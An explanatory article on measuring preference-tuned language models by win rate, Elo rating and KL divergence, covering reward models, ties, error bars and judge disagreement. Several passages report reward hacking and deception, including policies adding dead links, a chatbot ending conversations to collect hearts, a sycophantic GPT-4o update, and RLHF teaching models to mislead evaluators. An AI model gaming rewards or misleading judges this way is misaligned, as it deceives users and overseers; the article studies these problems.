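# Win rate, Elo ratings and KL divergence as measures of preference-tuned language models

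## How a language model is tuned on preferences and scored

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, given the text so far. After its initial training, mostly on text from the web, the model continues whatever text it receives, often without giving an answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then tunes it to produce answers that people prefer, or that a model of their choices scores highly. Researchers commonly describe the result with three numbers. Win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's. An Elo rating places a model on a single scale with many others. KL divergence (Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how much tuning has changed the model's probabilities.

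Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on RLHF, illustrates the effect of tuning with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". An untuned model, Llama 3.1 405B, named George W. Bush, then went on to mention a governor, a senator, an executive order and some calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through RLHF and related training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. As of 2026, RLHF is one of several training stages. Developers first teach the question-and-answer format with worked examples, and many add reinforcement learning on problems such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. Lambert sees RLHF as contributing largely to style and to preferences that are hard to quantify.

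Before learning from comparisons was used for chatbots, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used it to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. People watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long and picked the better one. The researchers then fitted a reward function to these choices and trained the agent to maximise it. The same motive applies to text, since a person can often recognise good behaviour without being able to demonstrate it or write it down as a formula.

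### One prompt through the pipeline

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the recipe to OpenAI's GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. One of the paper's illustrative prompts is "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career".

Contractors first wrote good answers to prompts of this kind, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. Further tuning starts from the resulting supervised model, which is called the reference model. It samples text from a probability distribution, so it can answer the career prompt in many ways. Suppose it writes answer a, which offers five suggestions with a sentence on how to begin each, and answer b, which only lists five nouns. A contractor reads both and picks answer a.

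That pick is one data point. To collect more comparisons per hour, Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank four to nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. They then built a reward model, which is a language model whose final layer outputs a single number instead of text. Training adjusts it until the answers people picked tend to score higher than the ones they passed over. The trained model can then score answers that no person has read.

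The last stage trains the policy, which is the language model under tuning, seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The policy begins as a copy of the reference model. It produces an answer to the career prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. InstructGPT went through this stage on 31,000 prompts without any human labels. In its basic form the training maximises

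average reward − β × KL divergence of the policy from the reference model,

where β sets the price of moving. Take β = 0.1 and an answer with a reward of 2.0 which the policy now gives about 148 times as often as the reference model would. The natural logarithm of 148 is 5, so the penalty is 0.5 and the answer nets 1.5. An answer with a reward of 1.7 whose probability has not changed nets the full 1.7 and comes out ahead. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes this penalty, in economic terms, as an adjustment cost.

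Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to mitigate over-optimisation, in which the reward keeps rising after the answers have stopped improving. This can happen because the reward model learned from contractors' choices among a limited range of answers, most of them from models close to the reference model. A policy that moves far from the reference model may produce text that scores well for reasons no contractor would endorse.

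### The Bradley-Terry probability

Turning picks into scores requires an assumption about how scores relate to choices. RLHF usually borrows it from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Each competitor has one positive strength, and the odds that one beats another equal the ratio of their strengths. If the strength of an answer is e raised to the power of its reward r, the probability that answer a beats answer b is

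P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any difference in reward into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give 0.5. If answer a to the career prompt scores 1.2 and answer b scores 0.2, the difference is 1, and the model predicts that people will pick a about 73% of the time. A difference of 3 gives about 95%.

Fitting the reward model means choosing the weights that make people's actual picks most probable. The training loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the observed pick. With the scores above, the loss is 0.31 if the person picked a and 1.31 if they picked b, so a surprising pick changes the weights more. The formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward changes no prediction, and a reward of 1.2 has no meaning by itself. Ouyang and colleagues set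 the zero point by shifting the rewards so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged 0.

The assumption can fail because the plain formula makes the better option almost certain to win once its lead is large enough, whereas people sometimes make mistakes however large the lead. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which caps every prediction at 95%. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) compared the predicted probabilities with held-out human choices. Reward models trained only on judgements of helpfulness predicted the frequencies of those choices very well, while models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly under-confident. The predictions were less reliable for high-scoring answers, which is a problem because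 training pushes the policy towards those answers.

Even where the Bradley-Terry model holds perfectly, a higher average reward does not guarantee more wins. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives an example with three answers, whose rewards are 0, log 2 and log 9, or roughly 0, 0.69 and 2.20. One policy always gives the middle answer, for an average reward of 0.69. Another gives the best answer one time in three and the worst answer otherwise, for an average of 0.73. The best answer beats the middle one 9 times in 11 and the worst beats it 1 time in 3, so the second policy wins only 49.5% of the time against the first, despite its higher average reward. Without a constraint on the policy, always giving the best answer would maximise both average reward and win rate, but RLHF constrains the policy through the KL penalty, so the training objective and the win rate can favour different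 policies.

### Results and movement

A model's win rate depends on its opponent. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, give or take 3 points. The figure fell to 71% when GPT-3 received a few worked examples in its prompt, although InstructGPT was unchanged. Elo ratings, which come from chess, condense many pairings into one number per model, and a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had crowdworkers chat with two models at once and choose between their replies at every turn, then fitted Elo ratings to the win rates.

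KL divergence compares the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to the same answers, so computing it needs no judge. It is zero when the two models behave identically. It measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, while win rate and Elo rating measure results in comparisons, so a policy can have a small KL divergence and a high win rate, or the reverse. If the reference model often breaks off mid-sentence, a policy tuned to fix only this fault may win most comparisons after a small movement. A policy tuned from the same model to answer every question in rhyme moves a long way and will probably lose most comparisons. Two policies can also each beat the reference model 70% of the time, one at a KL divergence of 5 and the other at 50, in which case the first reached the same win rate with far less change.

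### Quality, preference and alignment

A preference is a particular judge's choice between two answers under particular instructions. The quality of an answer is how well it meets the request by some standard apart from that choice, such as whether the facts are right, the code runs or the advice would help. Alignment is a property of the model that wrote the answer. Ouyang and colleagues call a model aligned if it acts in accordance with its users' intentions, and in practice they look for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

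A judge can reward an answer that only looks good, as a test item reported by Bai and colleagues shows. The prompt is a request for help understanding how the US presidential election works. One answer is an admission of ignorance with a suggestion to search the web. The other is a fluent but false explanation, in which there are 270 electors and a candidate needs at least 250 of them; in fact there are 538, and 270 is a majority. The reward model scored the false answer far higher. The item was unusually hard for the reward model because people wrote both answers by hand, and it had trained only on text from language models.

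People disagree about which answer is better, so a reward model has no single human preference to capture. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and Bai and colleagues found only about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers. Choices also depend on the instructions labellers receive. Ouyang and colleagues asked their contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A contractor following instructions could therefore pick different answers from the same pair at the two stages.

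A single comparison is even weaker evidence of alignment, which concerns what a model does across all the prompts it might meet, including those nobody compared. InstructGPT won its comparisons in large part by following instructions well, but when the researchers explicitly asked for toxic text, it produced much more of it than GPT-3 did. Win rates alone can also hide a model's low toxicity. On a toxicity benchmark, the supervised model was both the least toxic and the least preferred of those tested, possibly because it wrote very short or degenerate replies.

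### Proxy, target and Goodhart's law

Developers cannot directly optimise a model to be helpful and honest. Instead, they use contractors' choices between responses as a proxy, meaning a substitute that is easier to measure, and a reward model's score as a proxy for those choices. In experiments on the gap between a proxy and its target, the "proxy reward" is the score that training optimises, and the "gold reward" is the score that researchers treat as the truth.

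Goodhart's law describes what tends to happen to such substitutes: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart made the observation about monetary policy in 1975, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave it this usual wording.

Web links show how this could work in RLHF. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that lying is not helpful, yet the crowdworkers often preferred answers containing links that led nowhere. Someone who does not click a link may reasonably take it as a sign that the answer is well sourced. A reward model fitted to such preferences will score answers with links higher. The policy can then raise its reward during training by adding links. Since it can write a dead link as easily as a working one, a link is no longer informative once training optimises for it.

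A developer cannot determine from the law how much optimisation is too much. Optimising against a proxy is useful up to a point, as InstructGPT's gains over GPT-3 show, and finding that point requires a check against something closer to the target. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare versions of a policy saved at successive stages of training. The policy improved considerably, but its Elo ratings from these comparisons did not match those predicted from the reward model's scores. New human votes can expose errors specific to the reward model. They are much less effective at exposing errors the reward model learned from people, because a crowdworker who skipped the links when labelling training data will probably skip them during evaluation too.

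### Other methods, same scores

Not every preference-tuned model passes through all these stages. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) note in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that the standard pipeline has to hold four models in memory at once. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, a method that trains the policy directly on the picks, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO relies on a formula for the policy that best trades reward against the KL penalty, in which each answer's probability is its reference probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Rearranged, the formula gives the difference in reward between two answers from their probabilities under the policy and the reference model, and that difference can be used in the Bradley-Terry probability. Training therefore still uses the reference model,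 and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as implicit in DPO.

Training with AI feedback uses the same pipeline, but a language model makes some or all of the picks. Developers can also improve answers without changing the weights by using best-of-n, which draws n answers from a model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Win rate, Elo rating and KL divergence apply to all of these methods because they depend only on the answers produced and their probabilities. With AI feedback, the model that judges the comparisons for a win rate may also have supplied the picks for training. If so, the win rate partly measures how well the policy has fitted that judge.

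## What a win rate estimates, and how precisely

The share of comparisons a model wins in a test estimates an average over everything that could have turned out differently. For model A against model B,

W = E[ P(the judge prefers y_A to y_B, given x) ],

where x is a prompt from some collection, y_A and y_B are answers the two models sample for it, and E is the average over prompts and answers. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, break the quantity into four probability distributions: the prompts, each model's answers, and the judge's choices. An evaluator picks the prompts and the models, but can only observe how the judge chooses.

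Changing any of the four can change the win rate. If A wins 80% of coding prompts and 40% of requests for poems, its win rate is 60% on an even mix and 76% when nine in ten prompts are for coding. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy with a new reward model and had a language model compare its answers with those of other policies. The policy won 72% of comparisons outright against the supervised model, 55% against a policy trained with a standard reward model, and 42% against one trained with a stronger reward model called GoalRM. The 42% is itself an average of 50% on helpfulness prompts and 35% on harmlessness prompts.

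A win rate also depends on the judge. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) gave five language-model judges the same answers from 22 models. The correlation between a judge's ranking of the models and a ranking from human votes ranged from 0.33 to 0.51, where 1 means the same order. Sampling settings are also part of the win rate's definition, because a model that samples more randomly produces a different mix of answers.

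### Side-by-side tests and A/B tests

A side-by-side test takes place offline, on prompts the evaluator has chosen. In a live A/B test, a company randomly assigns its users to different models and compares what they do, such as how they rate answers or whether they return. Nobody sees two answers to the same prompt, so the test measures a difference in behaviour between groups of users, not a win rate in the strict sense.

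Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, ran such a test on Meta's chatbot. Users can attach a heart, called a Love Reaction, to any message, and do so for about one message in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these hearts and added its score, with a weight of 0.1 or 0.3, to rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then randomly assigned users to the baseline or one of the two new policies, with at least a million prompts for each. Love Reactions rose from 1.00 per thousand messages to about 1.10 with the smaller weight (a 9.7% increase) and about 1.28 with the larger (28%).

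An A/B test covers whole conversations and the prompts people really send, which a comparison of single answers leaves out, but the behaviour it measures is still a proxy. People often leave a heart when they end a conversation, and the more heavily tuned policy learned to end conversations itself. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, it asked about half as many follow-up questions, and its score from the helpfulness reward model fell by 16%. OpenAI's A/B test of a GPT-4o update in 2025 also looked favourable shortly before the company withdrew the update because it was sycophantic.

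Return visits are closer to what a company wants, but they are harder to model and take longer to observe. Han and colleagues found that when the share of hearts on a user's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the user's odds of being active in the second week were 8% higher. This is a correlation among users, so it does not establish that tuning a model for hearts would retain more users.

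Offline scores can predict live behaviour. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average predicted score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in Love Reactions. However, none of those versions had been trained directly on that score, and Goodhart's law is a reason to expect a weaker correlation once a model is.

### Ties and "both are bad"

Judges often declare ties, and evaluators count them in different ways. Yang and colleagues' policy won 42.3% of its comparisons with the GoalRM policy, tied 41.6% and lost 16.1%. They report 42.3% as the win rate, which looks like a defeat to anyone who takes 50% to mean equality. Counting each tie as half a win gives 63.1%, and dropping the ties gives 72.4%. All three figures come from the same verdicts, so a win rate is hard to interpret without the share of ties and the rule for counting them.

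Counting a draw as half a win treats it as evidence that the models are equal. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on three sets of votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. Between 30% and 40% of the votes were draws. GPT-4.1 graded the prompts behind 3,000 votes for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, but their likelihood was almost unrelated to the gap between the two models' ratings.

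If ties count as half a win, a mix of prompts that produces more ties can move a win rate towards 50% without any change in the models. Suppose model A wins 60% of decisive votes. Its win rate is 59% if 10% of all votes are ties and 56% if 40% are. Dropping the ties avoids this shift but leaves out how often the judge had no preference.

Voting sites often have a "both are bad" button too, and analysts commonly count these votes as ties. A win rate only compares models with each other, so it doesn't measure how often both fail. Suppose that out of 1,000 votes, A wins 350, B wins 250, 200 are ordinary ties and 200 are "both are bad". If each tie counts as half a win, A's win rate is 55%. It would also be 55% if all 400 voters who picked neither model had liked both answers, but here a fifth of all voters found neither answer acceptable.

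### How large the error is

Evaluators estimate a win rate from a sample of prompts and verdicts, so the estimate has sampling error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formulas. For n independent decisive votes and an observed win rate p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% confidence interval is p ± 1.96 standard errors. With 1,000 votes and p near 0.5, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points and the interval is ±3.1 points, so an observed win rate of 52% is compatible with a true win rate between about 49% and 55%. The error shrinks with the square root of n, so an interval of ±1 point takes about 9,600 votes.

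Counting ties as half a win makes the scores less spread out, so the yes-or-no formula overstates the error. The general formula for the standard error divides the standard deviation of the actual scores (0, ½ or 1) by √n. With Yang and colleagues' split of wins, ties and losses, 1,000 independent verdicts would give a win rate of 63.1% plus or minus 2.2 points, compared with 3.0 points under the yes-or-no formula.

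A test needs more votes than these intervals might suggest, because a real advantage can fail to show up in an unlucky sample. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculated how many decisive results a one-sided test needs for an 80% chance of detecting an advantage, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. The test needs 153 if the true win rate is 60% and 617 if it is 55%.

Comparing two models takes more prompts when each is judged only against a common baseline rather than directly against the other. A prompt then helps to separate the models only if they receive different verdicts, which happened on 45% to 61% of prompts, depending on the baseline. Detecting a 55% advantage therefore takes between 1,012 and 1,372 prompts, more than the 750 in Arena-Hard-v2.0, the benchmark studied.

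More votes reduce only this sampling error. If the judges favour long answers, 100,000 votes will estimate that biased preference very precisely.

### Pairing, clustering and the bootstrap

Two models compared against the same baseline should answer the same prompts. Some prompts are easier to win than others, and this shared difficulty cancels when the evaluator subtracts one model's result from the other's. Suppose A beats the baseline on 56% of 1,000 prompts and B on 52%. Treating the two results as separate samples gives A a lead of 4 points, plus or minus 4.4, so the lead could be due to chance. If the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5 across prompts, Miller's formula for paired differences reduces the margin of error to 3.1 points, and the lead becomes statistically significant. A live A/B test cannot use this method because its groups send different prompts, which is one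 reason it needs so many prompts.

Comparing more models makes a false alarm more likely. Six models form 15 pairs, and if the 15 tests were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 54%. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, extends Miller's paired and clustered calculations to any number of models and recommends correcting for the number of comparisons.

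The formulas so far also assume that votes are independent. One voter who casts ten votes may favour the same style every time, so those votes contain less information than ten from different people. A common approximation multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of votes per person and ρ is the correlation between votes by the same person. With 100 people casting ten votes each and ρ = 0.2, the variance is 2.8 times as large. The margin rises from 3.1 points to 5.2, the same as for about 360 independent votes. Related prompts cause the same problem. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent.

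In their A/B test, Han and colleagues assigned users at random but calculated the standard error as if every prompt were independent, although one user can send many prompts and some users give hearts much more readily than others. By their calculation, the 9.7% increase is significant (p = 0.034), but it would not be if the standard error were 8% larger. The 28% increase would still be significant if the standard error doubled.

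Evaluators can also estimate the error by resampling, a method called the bootstrap. For a paired bootstrap, a program draws 1,000 prompts at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats, and keeps both models' results for each prompt together. It calculates the difference in win rate, repeats the procedure several thousand times, and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of the differences. If votes cluster by voter, the program must instead draw voters, keeping all of each voter's votes together. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does the same for paraphrased questions, drawing each question together with all its paraphrases. It also cites a 2026 finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average over many questions, where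 the formulas give the same answer, and reserves it for complicated sampling schemes or estimators.

### Sharing the randomness between models

A language model uses random numbers to pick each token (a word or part of a word), so the quality of its answer to a prompt depends partly on chance. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, asked what happens if both models being compared use the same random numbers, in practice by running with the same random seed. Two identical models would then write identical answers, whereas with independent random numbers one would beat the other on some prompts by luck alone.

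On a prompt with one good and one bad answer, A might give the good answer 50% of the time and B 48%. With independent sampling, A wins 26% of the time, B wins 24%, and the rest are ties. With coupled sampling, under a technical condition that common samplers meet, B gives the good answer only when A does too, so A wins 2% of the time, B never wins, and the rest are ties. A leads by 2 points in both cases, but the share of comparisons with a winner falls from 50% to 2%.

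How ties are counted can change the ranking when there are more than two models. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with three models and two prompts, and average each model's outright wins over its two opponents. The last column adds the result of counting each tie as half a win.

| Model | Chance of good answer, prompt 1 | Chance of good answer, prompt 2 | Outright wins, independent | Outright wins, coupled | Ties as half, either method |
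|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 100% | 15.5% | 5.3% | 50.4% |
| 2 | 48% | 90% | 15.7% | 2.3% | 49.6% |
| 3 | 50% | 89% | 16.2% | 3.0% | 50.0% |

Model 1 ranks last under independent sampling but first under coupled sampling. This reversal occurs only because ties earn no credit. If a tie counts as half a win, both methods rank model 1 first, because coupling does not change one model's lead over another when there are only two possible answers. It may change the lead when answers are open-ended and their quality can take many levels.

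The researchers then compared six models from the Llama family, three of which were compressed versions of the 8-billion-parameter model. Each model answered 500 prompts from real chatbot users, using ten random seeds, and GPT-4o judged pairs of responses. Coupling increased ties between the 8-bit compressed version and the original by 24%, and ties between the 8-bit version and the other two compressed versions by 11% and 15%. Under independent sampling, the original and the 8-bit version shared first place, with average win rates of 38.6% and 38.3%. Under coupled sampling, their win rates fell to 36.7% and 35.6%, and the original alone ranked first. The win rate of the smallest model, which differs most from the rest, hardly changed.

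The experiment used a single judge and counted outright wins, so part of the change probably comes from the extra ties. Coupling is most useful for close relatives, such as two checkpoints of one policy, and the method as tested requires models with the same token vocabulary. It also measures something slightly different from the independent win rate, which describes the situation of a person choosing between two models, whose answers will be sampled independently.

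### What the number leaves out

Suppose two models answer 100 prompts and a judge scores each answer out of 10. On 70 prompts, model A scores 7.5 and model B scores 7. On the other 30, A scores 3 and B scores 7. A's win rate is 70%, but its average score is 6.15 against B's 7. Whether A is the better choice depends on how much a bad answer matters. The win rate doesn't reflect this, since it would be 70% whether the 30 lost prompts were about party games or drug doses.

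Judges can record roughly how large a win is. *Before the Action* (2026), a benchmark of how well models generate hypotheses, has its judge choose among five verdicts, from "significantly better" to significantly worse, worth 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. If A's 70 wins are slight and its 30 losses heavy, it scores 52.5% on this scale. That is much closer to even than its 70% win rate, but it is still above half because the scale gives a disastrous answer the same 0 as one that is merely much worse. Using margins can also reduce the number of prompts needed to detect a small advantage. In a simulation by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, a test that used margins needed 930 prompts, compared with 1,143 for a test that counted only wins and losses.

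An average win rate also leaves out how the wins are distributed. A 70% win rate may mean that 70% of people prefer model A on every prompt, or that everyone prefers model A on 70% of the prompts and model B on the rest. In the second case, a user could get better responses by sending each prompt to the model preferred for it than by using either model alone.

A separate problem is that the baseline affects how well win rates distinguish two models. If A beats an old baseline on 98% of 1,000 prompts and B beats it on 97%, the one-point gap is smaller than the 1.4-point margin of error for an unpaired comparison. But those win rates correspond to odds of 49 to 1 and about 32 to 1, so under the Bradley-Terry model A would win about 60% of direct comparisons with B. A direct test on 1,000 prompts would easily detect that difference.

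A baseline that nearly always wins causes the same problem. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried each of their 22 models as the baseline on Arena-Hard-v2.0. OpenAI's o3, the strongest, beat all the other models on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts gave no information about how the others compared. With DeepSeek-v3 as judge, the ranking based on o3 had a correlation of only 0.32 with the ranking from human votes, compared with 0.58 for the best baseline, Qwen3 32B. They recommend a baseline from the middle of the group under test. Such a baseline has to be replaced as models improve, and win rates against the new one can't be compared with older win rates.

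### Zhang and Ranganath's case for win rate

Zhang and Ranganath argue that win rate is the only evaluation grounded in preference data. An evaluation based only on pairwise preferences, they say, must meet two conditions. Preference-consistency requires that, when there is one prompt and each model has only one possible answer, a model's score rises with the probability that the judge prefers its answer. Prevalence-consistency requires that prompts and answers count in proportion to how often they occur, so if a model gives one kind of answer 90% of the time, that kind must carry 90% of the weight in its score.

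They prove that only one family of scores meets both conditions:

E[ h(P(the judge prefers y_A to y_B, given x)) ],

where h is any strictly increasing function. Leaving the probability unchanged gives the ordinary win rate. The conditions exclude some familiar measures. DPO's training loss, for example, uses a fixed set of answers that the policy may seldom give, so the loss can improve while the win rate falls. This supports choosing between checkpoints of a DPO model by win rate.

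The choice of h can reverse a comparison. Setting h to the logarithm of the odds, for example, gives strong preferences more weight. Suppose 75% of judges prefer A on 70% of the prompts, and only 1% prefer it on the other 30%. A is ahead on ordinary win rate, at 52.8%, but behind on average log-odds, at −0.61. Both scores satisfy the theorem, and preference data cannot determine which to use. Average reward also belongs to the family if the Bradley-Terry model holds, since it then equals the average log-odds plus a constant. That is why average reward and win rate were higher for different policies in the example from *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*.

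No choice of h recovers how much better the winning answer is, either, because a preference probability measures how consistently judges choose one answer. Nearly all judges may prefer a paragraph without a typo to the same paragraph with one, though the difference is trivial, while judges may split evenly between two medical answers even though one is dangerous. Distinguishing these cases requires scores, facts or outcomes from outside the comparisons.

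Prevalence-consistency is also a value judgement. It requires averaging over prompts, which rules out scoring a model by its worst category. A developer who cares most about rare but serious failures has reason to reject the condition, or to give prompts that expose those failures more weight in the collection, which the theorem allows. The theorem also leaves the choice of baseline open, and a baseline that nearly always wins or loses makes it harder to tell models apart. The theorem therefore supports win rate as a summary of what a given judge prefers, on given prompts, against a given opponent.

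## What human judges reward besides quality

The people who judge answers for a win rate may disagree about the same pair, most of them may make the same mistake, and their standards may change from year to year. Collecting more votes helps with only some of these problems.

### How often judges agree

Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers agreed on 63% of pairs, which is not far above the 50% expected by chance. Bai and colleagues had assessed the crowdworkers mainly by how sophisticated their conversations with the model were, without checking whether their choices matched anyone else's. About 20 crowdworkers supplied some 80% of the data, so a few people's habits could strongly influence the reward model.

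More recent figures for broad judgements are lower still. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people judged pairs from the dataset Anthropic published, and their choices matched the original labels 56.1% of the time. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed with one another on 56.0% of pairs.

Many studies instead report a coefficient, such as Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, on which 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. When two options are equally common, the coefficient is roughly 2a − 1, where a is the share of pairs on which two judges agree, so 63% agreement gives 0.26 and 56% gives 0.12. Crowd workers also score low on other text-labelling tasks. Across tasks from 14 papers, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found an average alpha of 0.199 between crowd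 workers and other human coders, compared with 0.329 between language models and those same coders.

Judges tend to agree more when the question is narrower. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed on 69% of comparisons when asked only about helpfulness and 67% when asked only about safety, but 62% when asked for a single overall preference. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three annotators compared pairs using four defined criteria and reached a kappa of 0.71. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), clinical experts rated specific qualities of emotional-support answers, with a kappa of 0.80 for how far an answer soothed the user and 0.69 for how far it reframed the problem. An overall preference also requires judges to weigh such qualities against each other, and careful judges can weigh them differently.

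Agreement also depends on how far apart the two answers are. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) describes human judgements on summaries that OpenAI collected in 2020. Researchers agreed on about 65% of comparisons between two summaries from the same policy, and on about 80% when one summary came from a person and the other from a supervised model. Discussing the comparisons raised agreement to about 95%. On one pair of summaries, 22 annotators split 11 to 11, while on another pair all 22 agreed. Agreement should therefore fall as competing models become closer in quality, even if judges are just as careful.

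### What disagreement does to a win rate

Suppose that one answer in each pair really is better, and that each judge picks it with probability q, independently of the others. Two judges then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², so agreement of 63% corresponds to a q of about 0.755. If a flawless judge would give model A a win rate of W, these judges give it

½ + (2q − 1)(W − ½).

If judges agree with each other 63% of the time, a true win rate of 80% appears as 65%. It appears as 70% with judges who agree 73% of the time, as Ouyang and colleagues' contractors did, and as 60% with judges who agree 56% of the time. Two models therefore look closer in quality when judges agree less often, which makes win rates from different groups of judges hard to compare. The better model stays ahead, but detecting a small lead at 63% agreement takes about 3.8 times as many votes as with flawless judges.

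Adding votes on new pairs makes the 65% more precise but doesn't move it towards 80%. Having several people judge each pair and taking the majority vote raises the expected win rate, to 71% with three judges per pair.

The same 63% agreement could arise without any mistakes. Suppose that on every pair, about three quarters of people prefer one answer and a quarter prefer the other because their tastes differ. A 65% win rate would then accurately measure what this population chooses, and the 71% from majority voting would exaggerate it. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) cites earlier research in which majority voting erased real differences between annotators. An agreement figure alone cannot separate mistakes from differences in taste. Asking the same people again later would help, because random mistakes should change between the two occasions, unlike stable tastes.

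Asking judges for their reasons is less useful, because people readily justify choices they did not make. After some of the comparisons in his experiment, Wu showed participants the answer they had rejected, told them they had selected it, and asked them why. They missed 91% of these swaps, and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four of theirs. One participant chose a reasonable answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the accuracy of the rejected answer, which described Lucifer as a planet. A plausible explanation is therefore poor evidence of how someone chose. Because the swaps came after the vote, the experiment does not show that the original choices were random.

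### Assertive answers and unnoticed errors

Judges can also agree and still be wrong. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, first tested which faults an overall score reflects. One group of crowdworkers checked 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers for ten kinds of error, and a separate group rated the same texts from 1 to 5 by the criteria they thought important. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the user's request lowered it much less.

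Even when people look for a specific error, their general impression of an answer affects what they find. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer that the model had written for a different prompt. These answers were irrelevant but no less factual than usual, and the researchers had told them to judge facts regardless of the request. The crowdworkers still reported more factual errors in these answers.

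To test the effect of tone, the researchers put an instruction before each prompt. One version told the model to answer cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, and another told it to answer authoritatively and persuasively, as if it knew the topic well. Crowdworkers marked errors without seeing the instruction, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. The factual error rates below exclude refusals, which became far more common under the cautious instruction.

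| Tone requested | Errors marked by crowdworkers | Errors found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in assertive answers and the most in cautious ones, while the researchers found the opposite. The crowdworkers reported errors more than half as often as the researchers did in cautious answers, but only about a tenth as often in assertive ones, although their instructions asked them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google.

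The evidence that judges missed errors is stronger than the evidence that the styles differed in true accuracy. The 300 checked answers covered five styles, or about 60 each if evenly divided, so a rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 10 points. The researchers also say their own annotations are not strictly unbiased. Besides differing in tone, the cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. However, the 22-point gap between the two counts for assertive answers is too large for sampling error to explain.

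Ratings of assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with ratings of quality. Some of this may be justified, since confident wording is appropriate when an answer is correct. But training on such ratings can reward confident wording whether or not the answer is correct. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B Chat, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same rated quality. They present this finding as preliminary because the two models also differed in other ways.

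### When training makes errors harder to spot

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how training a model to optimise for approval affects judges' accuracy, using tasks with known answers. In the reading task, QuALITY, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Evaluators had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, APPS, they had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

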